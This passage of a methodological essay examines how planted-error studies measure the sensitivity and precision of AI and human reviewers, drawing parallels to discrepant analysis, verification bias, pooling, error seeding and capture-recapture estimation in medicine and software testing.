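| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% | 4 to 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 4 |

When GPT 5 listed the planted error, it put something else first about 77% of the time. Its accuracy was still rising at the ten-passage limit, and the researchers suggest that a longer list might have raised it further. The limit hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, which usually stopped after four passages. The ranking also depends on how many passages are counted. Grok 4 beats DeepSeek's model when only the first counts but falls well behind when all ten do.

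Nobody checked whether the higher-ranked passages contained real flaws, so these figures show how much crowding out could matter, not how often it happened. Using peer-reviewed papers should have reduced crowding out. But the filter for easy errors may have increased it, because an error was more likely to pass the filter if the model that planted it later found other things to report in that paper.

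Reviewer3, a commercial system, and coarse, an open-source one, select 5 to 10 high-priority comments instead of listing every problem. Nguyen and colleagues, who also planted errors in papers from eight fields, think this is why the two systems caught so few of them. Reviewer3 caught 26.5% and coarse, using a DeepSeek model, caught 20.7%, while GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview caught 71.6%. The same DeepSeek model caught 31.0% when given only the paper and one prompt.

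Short lists can't be the whole explanation. On the conference papers, the DeepSeek model with a single prompt averaged only 3.7 comments, compared with Reviewer3's 7.4. If it was similarly brief on the papers with planted errors, it caught more of those errors with fewer comments. Reviewer3's other comments may have identified real flaws that mattered more than the planted ones, or they may have been false claims. Nobody can tell which without verdicts on those comments.

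Zubeldia and colleagues looked for a related effect, in which a blatant planted error distracts the reviewer from others in the same copy. They had assigned the severity levels at random, so they could compare detection rates according to the most severe of the other three errors:

| Most severe other error in the copy | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Subtle | 47% |
| Clear | 50% |
| Blatant | 45% |

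The last two rows differ by 4.9 percentage points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from an 11.8-point drop to a 1.2-point rise. This doesn't clearly show distraction, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable effect either.

We also can't tell from this test whether having other errors in the copy matters at all, because almost every altered copy had four. Testing that would take copies with one error each, which means twelve altered copies per paper instead of three. Even for five papers, the extra reviews would have cost about as much as the whole astrophysics experiment. We can conclude even less from the result about unplanted flaws, which were in every copy.

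### Studies that count only the planted errors

Litvak did not calculate precision, but we can work it out from his counts by scoring only planted errors as correct. Reviewer3 caught the fewest errors, 30 out of 100, but would have the highest precision, at 24%, because it made only 125 comments. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning caught 66 but would have the lowest, at 9%, because it made 704 comments.

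Nguyen and colleagues also left precision out of their planted-error test, because they had no experts to tell existing flaws from invented ones.

They did collect some evidence from the public. Users of a free online version of OpenAIReview saw 27,587 comments and voted on 690 of them, with 407 likes and 283 dislikes. An AI judge sorted the disliked comments by the probable reason:

| Probable reason for the dislike | Share |
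|---|---|
| The comment was false | 38.5% |
| The comment was correct, but the author dismissed it | 22.3% |
| The comment was a nitpick | 17.3% |
| The comment asked for unreasonable detail | 15.2% |
| The system had misread the file | 6.4% |

The remaining comment was unclear. These figures can't provide a false-positive rate, because users voted on only 2.5% of the comments and probably chose the ones they felt strongly about. A dislike is also poor evidence that a flag is false, because more than a third of the disliked comments were either nitpicks or correct points that the author dismissed.

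### Trials with human reviewers

Medical journals ran planted-error studies long before AI reviewers existed. Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. The trial found that neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports improved detection.

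The main outcome was the number of weaknesses each reviewer commented on. Valid criticism of anything else in the paper did not affect this score. This resembles excluded scoring, but the researchers didn't need to verify the other criticisms because they didn't calculate precision.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training between papers had little effect.

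That trial also rated each review's overall quality, separately from the errors found. Reviewers could get credit there for criticising an unplanted flaw, but the rating would combine that credit with everything else that makes a review good, as CriticGPT's overall ratings did. Neither trial's main outcomes included a count of valid criticisms of unplanted flaws or of false criticisms, so the low detection figures don't measure how much else the reviewers noticed.

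Human reviewers may also leave out flaws they have noticed, even when nobody sets a limit. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly took part in a *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors, possibly the one by Godlee and colleagues. She recalled in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that her review listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller list, which the journal never requested. Her review could have scored at most three out of eight, and less if any of those three flaws was already in the original paper.

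Stopping early probably doesn't explain most of the errors that reviewers missed in the later trial. Reviewers who recommended rejection had the most reason to stop once they had made their case, yet they found more errors than reviewers who did not. For each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected it pointed out that the way it assigned patients to treatments was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

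## What goes wrong when only flagged flaws are checked?

A study can correct a reviewer's precision by counting valid criticisms of unplanted flaws, which neither of the medical trials did. Precision depends only on the reviewer's flags, and experts can check each one. But sensitivity also depends on the flaws that nobody flagged. If researchers add to the answer key only the unplanted flaws that the reviewer found, they will overestimate the reviewer's sensitivity.

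### How verified flaws inflate sensitivity

Suppose a piece of software contains 100 planted bugs and 100 unplanted ones. A rater finds 60 planted bugs and 30 unplanted ones, and makes 50 false claims. Experts correctly judge all 80 unmatched flags and add the 30 real bugs to the answer key.

| Answer key | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 60/100 | 60% |
| Planted bugs and the unplanted ones the rater found | 90/130 | 69% |
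| All bugs | 90/200 | 45% |

The numerator and denominator both include the 30 verified bugs but omit the 70 unplanted bugs that the rater missed. In effect, the rater scores 30 out of 30 on unplanted bugs after finding only 30% of them.

This kind of addition can never lower the score. Suppose a rater has caught *a* of *b* listed flaws, with *a* smaller than *b*, and researchers add *m* newly verified flaws to both numbers. The change in sensitivity is

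(a + m)/(b + m) − a/b = [b(a + m) − a(b + m)] / [b(b + m)] = m(b − a) / [b(b + m)]

Every factor in the last expression is positive, so the score rises. If a rater found only 5 of the unplanted bugs, their score would go from 60% to 62% (65/105), although their true sensitivity is 32.5% (65/200).

Mistakes in verification also raise the score. If the experts tossed a coin for each of the 80 unmatched flags, they would accept about 40, and sensitivity would be 100/140, or 71%, slightly higher than with perfect verification.

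### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers argued about this problem in the 1990s. They often have to compare a new test with an established one that makes mistakes. For example, tests that amplify DNA could detect chlamydia infections that were missed by the older method of growing the bacteria in a cell culture. Each of these infections counted as a false positive for the new test.

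To correct for this, researchers ran a third test on the samples where the two tests disagreed, and changed the older test's result wherever the third test contradicted it. They called this *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. Hadgu (1996) criticised its use for the new chlamydia tests in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*. The epidemiologist William Miller stated the objection in the title of a 1998 paper, *Bias in Discrepant Analysis: When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*.

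The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, now advises against the practice. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) works through an example with 220 patients:

| New test | Older test | Patients | Patients who have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
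| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The new test's true sensitivity is 44 of 51, or 86%. Measured against the older test, it is 40 of 44, or 91%. Researchers who recheck only the nine disagreements will change the older test's result for eight patients, five in the second row and three in the third. The new test then seems to catch 45 of 46 cases, or 98%. Nobody retests the six patients in the last row whom both tests missed.

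Rechecking only the disagreements can turn them into agreements, but it can't turn agreements into disagreements. The FDA points out that the apparent agreement would improve even if a coin toss replaced the third test used for rechecking.

In a planted-error study, the critic corresponds to the new test and the answer key to the older one. Experimenters usually recheck in only one direction, since they have little reason to doubt that a planted flaw is real. The unplanted flaws the critic missed are like the six patients in the last row. OpenAI's test of CriticGPT on "flawless" answers had the same gap, because contractors rechecked only the answers the critic had flagged.

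Some medical researchers recalculate their results this way. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes follow-up tests on 62 discrepant results. The tests left 34 unresolved, and the paper then reports that positive agreement improved to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also describes an investigation of discrepancies, but it reports the findings separately and leaves the original performance figures unchanged. A planted-error study can do the same by listing verified unplanted flaws next to its sensitivity figure.

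### Is rechecking better than keeping a bad reference?

Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that using a reference known to be wrong also biases the results, sometimes much more. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical case in which a test's sensitivity appears to be 67% when it is really 98%. They agree with the critics that rechecking the disagreements always raises the figures, but if the original figure is too low, the higher one can be closer to the truth.

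Their own worked example, with 3,000 samples, is a case of this. They did not calculate what discrepant analysis would give, but their numbers imply 98.6%:

| Estimate of the new test's sensitivity | FDA's example | Hawkins and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|
| Against the older test | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| After rechecking the disagreements | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| True value | 86.3% | 95.6% |

Rechecking more than doubles the error in the FDA's example and roughly halves it in the other example. Without knowing the true value, a researcher can't tell whether rechecking increased or reduced the error.

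*Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) examined the defence for the chlamydia tests. It concluded that discrepant analysis estimated *specificity*, the share of uninfected people who test negative, with a small bias, generally smaller than the bias from using culture alone. The estimates of sensitivity were less dependable, because their accuracy depended critically on whether culture never gave false positives or very occasionally did.

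For planted-error studies, the defence works best for precision. In the software example, verification corrects the rater's precision from 43% (60/140) to 64% (90/140).

Whether the revision improves the sensitivity estimate depends on how easy the planted bugs are to find compared with the natural ones. In the example, the rater's true sensitivity to all bugs is 45%, so revising the estimate from 60% to 69% makes it worse. If the rater had instead found 90 of the unplanted bugs, the true figure would be 75% (150/200), and the revised estimate of 79% (150/190) would be closer than the original 60%. This could happen when the planted bugs are harder to find than the natural ones, as CriticGPT's were.

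### Checking a sample of what nobody flagged

In statistics, *verification bias* is the error that arises when a test's result influences which cases researchers check. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. Researchers check a sample of the positive cases and a sample of the negative ones, find the share of each sample that has the condition, and apply that share to the whole group the sample came from.

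To use this in a planted-error study, researchers need countable units, such as functions in a program. Suppose the software in the example has 1,000 functions, with at most one bug in each. Of the 900 functions without planted bugs, the rater flagged 80 (30 correctly) and left 820 unflagged. Experts then read a random 164 of those 820 and find bugs in 14.

bugs missed = 820 × 14/164 = 70

sensitivity to unplanted bugs = 30 / (30 + 70) = 30%

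Adding the planted bugs gives 90/200, or 45%, which is the true figure. The experts read a fifth of the unflagged functions instead of all of them. This makes the estimate less precise, since a different random sample might have contained 8 buggy functions, or 20. With a 95% margin of error, the number of missed bugs is between about 39 and 101, and overall sensitivity is between 39% and 53%. Even the upper end is well below the 69% from checking only the flags.

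Hawkins and colleagues calculated how much work such sampling can save in medicine. In their example, 800 accurate follow-up tests, 200 for each combination of results, gave about the same precision as using the accurate test on 1,450 patients from the start.

The correction works only if an unflagged function's chance of being checked doesn't depend on whether it is flawed. If the experts pick the unflagged functions that look suspicious, they will probably find more bugs per function than they would in a random sample, and the estimate of missed bugs will be too high. The experts also have to recognise the bugs. If they overlook half of them, they find 7 in the sample instead of 14, and the estimate of overall sensitivity rises to 55% (90/165).

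Papers and proofs are harder to divide into units. A contradiction between a paper's abstract and its results spans two passages, and a missing control group can't be assigned to any one passage. An expert who reads a random paragraph may be unable to notice either flaw.

A 2019 systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, found 48 statistical methods for correcting verification bias, but reported that researchers had used only a few of them in published clinical work. It also described modified forms of discrepant analysis that recheck some of the agreeing results, but said it was still unclear whether these remove enough of the bias.

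### Pooled answer keys and new critics

Researchers who compare several critics can build a larger answer key by combining everything the critics found. Search engine researchers call this *pooling*. No one can read millions of documents to decide which are relevant to a query, so in evaluations such as the Text Retrieval Conference, which began in 1992, assessors read only the top results from each participating system. Every document outside the pool then counts as irrelevant.

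Pooling is fairer than giving each critic its own key, because a critic loses points for missing an unplanted flaw that another critic found. But it disadvantages any critic that did not contribute to the pool.

Suppose the rater in the example is critic C, which found 30 unplanted bugs. Critic D found 40, including 20 of the same ones, so the pool has 50 unplanted bugs and the full key has 150 bugs. Critic E, tested after the pool was built, finds 60 planted bugs and 50 unplanted ones, but only 20 of those unplanted bugs are in the pool.

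| Answer key | Critic C | Critic E |
|---|---|---|
| Pool from C and D | 90/150 = 60% | 80/150 = 53% |
| Pool from C, D and E | 90/180 = 50% | 110/180 = 61% |
| All 200 bugs | 90/200 = 45% | 110/200 = 55% |

With the old key, E looks worse than C because it found bugs that C and D had missed. The key also lowers E's precision by counting 30 of its correct flags as false alarms. Verifying those flags and adding them to the key puts the two critics in the right order.

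Researchers then have to rescore C too. If they compare E's new score of 61% with the 60% they published for C a year earlier, they will conclude that the critics are about equally good, although E found 20 more bugs. Rescoring an old critic requires its individual flags, so a study that publishes only summary figures can't serve as a baseline once the key has grown.

Researchers can estimate the penalty for a critic that didn't contribute to the answer key by removing the bugs that only one contributor found and rescoring that contributor. Critic C was the only one to find 10 of the bugs in the first pool. Without those, C's score falls from 90/150, or 60%, to 80/140, or 57%. The penalty may be larger for a new critic that works very differently from the contributors.

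Litvak's study of psychology papers allows a rough test of pooling, because he knew how many errors he had planted. His eleven systems together caught 93 of the 100. If those 93 errors had served as the answer key, the best system's sensitivity would have been 76% (71/93) instead of 71%, and the worst system's 32% instead of 30%. A large and varied pool can therefore give fairly accurate estimates of sensitivity, at least for errors like these. But the key would have left out the seven errors that every system missed. All seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the paper reported all of its measures.

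### Estimating missed flaws from planted ones

Reading unflagged material takes time, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate how many flaws were missed from the flaws they already have. PROBE's researchers extrapolated from the pace at which maintainers fixed bugs. A much older method uses planted bugs. In 1970, Gerald Weinberg described planting bugs to train and motivate programmers. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, soon proposed using planted bugs to estimate how many real bugs a program still contains.

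Mills's *error-seeding* formula assumes that a tester who catches 60% of the planted bugs also catches 60% of the others:

unplanted bugs = unplanted bugs found × planted bugs / planted bugs found

In the software example, this gives 30 × 100/60 = 50 unplanted bugs, but there are 100. The estimate is too low because the rater found unplanted bugs half as often as planted ones. If the planted bugs had been the harder kind, the estimate would have been too high: a rater who found 30 planted and 60 unplanted bugs would get an estimate of 200.

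A margin of error doesn't reveal the mistake. Finding 60 of 100 planted bugs is consistent with a catch rate between about 50% and 69%, which gives an estimate of 43 to 60 unplanted bugs. That range looks reassuringly narrow, but it excludes the correct number.

The formula also can't improve an estimate of sensitivity. With 50 unplanted bugs, overall sensitivity is (60 + 30)/(100 + 50), or 60%, the same as for planted bugs alone. The two always match because the formula applies the planted catch rate to the unplanted bugs.

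Even when reviewers catch planted and real bugs at similar rates, the estimate of how many bugs remain can be far off. The AI reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* caught 495 of 504 planted hardware bugs and 476 of 504 real ones. From these catches, Mills's formula would give an estimate of 476 × 504/495 ≈ 485 real bugs, only 4% too low. But it would imply that the reviewers had missed 9 real bugs, when they had missed 28. Someone deciding whether a design is ready for production would care about the number of bugs missed.

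### Estimating missed flaws from two raters

Two raters working separately can provide an estimate without any planted flaws. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

With raters, the first one's findings serve as the marked fish. If the first rater found *n₁* flaws, the second found *n₂*, and *m* flaws are on both lists, then the second rater caught about *m*/*n₁* of all flaws. The estimated total is

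N = n₂ / (m/n₁) = n₁ × n₂ / m

Researchers therefore need to know how many flaws each rater found and which flaws both found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops methods for factory inspections where nobody recorded the overlap, and compares their precision with that of capture-recapture.

Critics C and D found 30 and 40 of the 100 unplanted bugs. If they made their discoveries independently, D would have found 40% of C's 30 bugs, an overlap of 12. The table shows how the estimate changes when the overlap is larger:

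| Bugs that both found | Different bugs found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 58 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 |
| 30 | 40 | 40 |

In the pooling example, the overlap was 20. One possible reason is that 40 of the 100 bugs are of a kind that neither critic notices. Suppose C finds half of the other 60 and D finds two-thirds of them, independently. They will then share 20 bugs, and the formula will return 60, which counts the bugs this pair could find but omits the other 40. In the last row, D found everything that C did, so the formula implies that no bugs are left.

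Running the same model twice is likely to produce this result. Litvak ran the general-purpose models on his papers three times, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. If GPT-5.5 caught the same 71 errors in two runs, the formula would give a total of 71 × 71/71 = 71 errors, leaving out the 29 planted errors that both runs missed.

Different models may have similar blind spots too. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared AI models with experts in assessing research on whether microbes contribute to cancer. When asked about a paper's limitations, the models tended to emphasise the same ones, while the experts usually named different, complementary ones. This doesn't prove that the models overlook the same things, since they might agree because those limitations are the most important. Either way, an overlap larger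 than chance makes the capture-recapture estimate of the number of flaws too low.

The same study shows how unstable the formula is with small numbers. A human evaluator found four errors in how the papers presented their results. GPT-5 found one of those and three that the human had missed. The two lists have four errors each and share one, so the estimate is 4 × 4/1 = 16 errors. If they had shared two, the estimate would have been 8, and if they had shared none, the formula would have divided by zero.

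Other mistakes push the estimate up. Two raters with different specialities, such as statistics and citations, will share few findings even if together they have missed very little. The overlap also shrinks when a judge doesn't recognise that two flags describe the same flaw. False claims that the verifier accepts lengthen the lists, usually without adding to the overlap. If C and D each had 10 such claims, the estimate would be 40 × 50/20 = 100, which is the right total only because the false claims cancelled out the effect of the blind spots.

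Experimenters who have planted flaws can test the method before relying on it by applying the formula to the planted flaws that each critic found and comparing the estimate with the number they planted. An estimate of 70 when they planted 100 suggests that the critics share blind spots. An accurate estimate is weaker evidence that they don't, because they may share blind spots only for natural flaws.

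A random sample avoids the need for independent raters, but someone must still be able to recognise the flaws. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) compared the approaches in simulations of 5,000 people, 500 of whom had a disease, where some diagnoses were wrong. In one setting, with 100 people in the random sample, the standard two-list formula averaged 697 cases, while an estimate from the random sample alone averaged 496. The estimates from the sample alone had a standard deviation of 148, so a small sample may be well off in any one study even though it is right on average.

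### Weighting flaws by how rarely critics catch them

Litvak suggested a more detailed version of error seeding. He had planted errors evenly across categories and did not know how common each category is in real papers, so his benchmark might give too much weight to rare errors. His idea is to have the best system, or all of them together, look for errors in ordinary papers, sort the findings by type, and multiply each count to make up for the errors that the systems miss. If systems catch only 10% of one type, there are assumed to be ten times as many as they found. (Litvak calls the multiplier the inverse of the false negative rate, but his example uses the inverse of the catch rate, which is what the method requires.)

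This amounts to applying Mills's formula separately to each type of error. It can correct the failure in the software example if the planted and unplanted bugs differ only in their mix of types. Suppose most of the planted bugs were wrong calculations, which the rater usually notices, and most of the unplanted ones were missing checks, which the rater usually overlooks:

| Type of bug | Planted | Planted bugs caught | Catch rate | Unplanted bugs caught | Estimated unplanted bugs |
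|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 80 | 56 | 70% | 14 | 14/0.7 = 20 |
| Missing check | 20 | 4 | 20% | 16 | 16/0.2 = 80 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60% | 30 | 100 |

The combined catch rate of 60% led to an estimate of 50 bugs, whereas the separate rates give the correct total of 100.

Litvak acknowledges that the method fails for types of error that no system catches, and thinks it probably won't work yet for that reason. If the systems catch none of the planted errors of some type, they will probably report none in ordinary papers either, and multiplying zero findings can't produce an estimate. The seven omissions that every system missed may well be of such a type.

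The estimate is also unreliable when the rater catches few planted errors, because the multiplier depends on those few catches. The rater caught 4 of the 20 planted missing checks, which is consistent with a true catch rate between about 8% and 42%. The 16 unplanted missing checks the rater found could then mean a true total of anywhere from 38 to 200. Litvak's benchmark spreads 100 errors over 62 types, fewer than two per type, so for most types the measured catch rate could only be about 0%, 50% or 100%. He would need to plant many more errors or use much broader categories.

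The planted errors of a given type must also be as easy to find as the natural ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar problem in estimating how much of what people see on an online platform breaks the rules. If researchers correct an AI labeller's totals using error rates measured on a convenient set of examples, the correction will be wrong when the content that reaches the most people is also the hardest to classify, because those error rates don't apply to it. Similarly, if the rater catches 20% of planted missing checks but only 10% of natural ones, the estimate for that type will be half the true number.

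Estimating the total number of errors from several systems' pooled findings requires their combined catch rate. Litvak mentions pooling the findings but describes the catch rate as an average. Suppose each system catches 10% of one type of error and all of them together catch 40%. In papers with 100 such errors, the pool would contain 40. Multiplying by ten, based on the average rate, would give an estimate of 400 instead of 100, because the correct multiplier is 2.5.

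False claims may be the most serious obstacle, because the multiplier applies to them too. For a type with a 10% catch rate, each false claim in the count adds ten nonexistent errors to the estimate. Claims about the types that are hardest for critics to catch therefore need the most careful verification.
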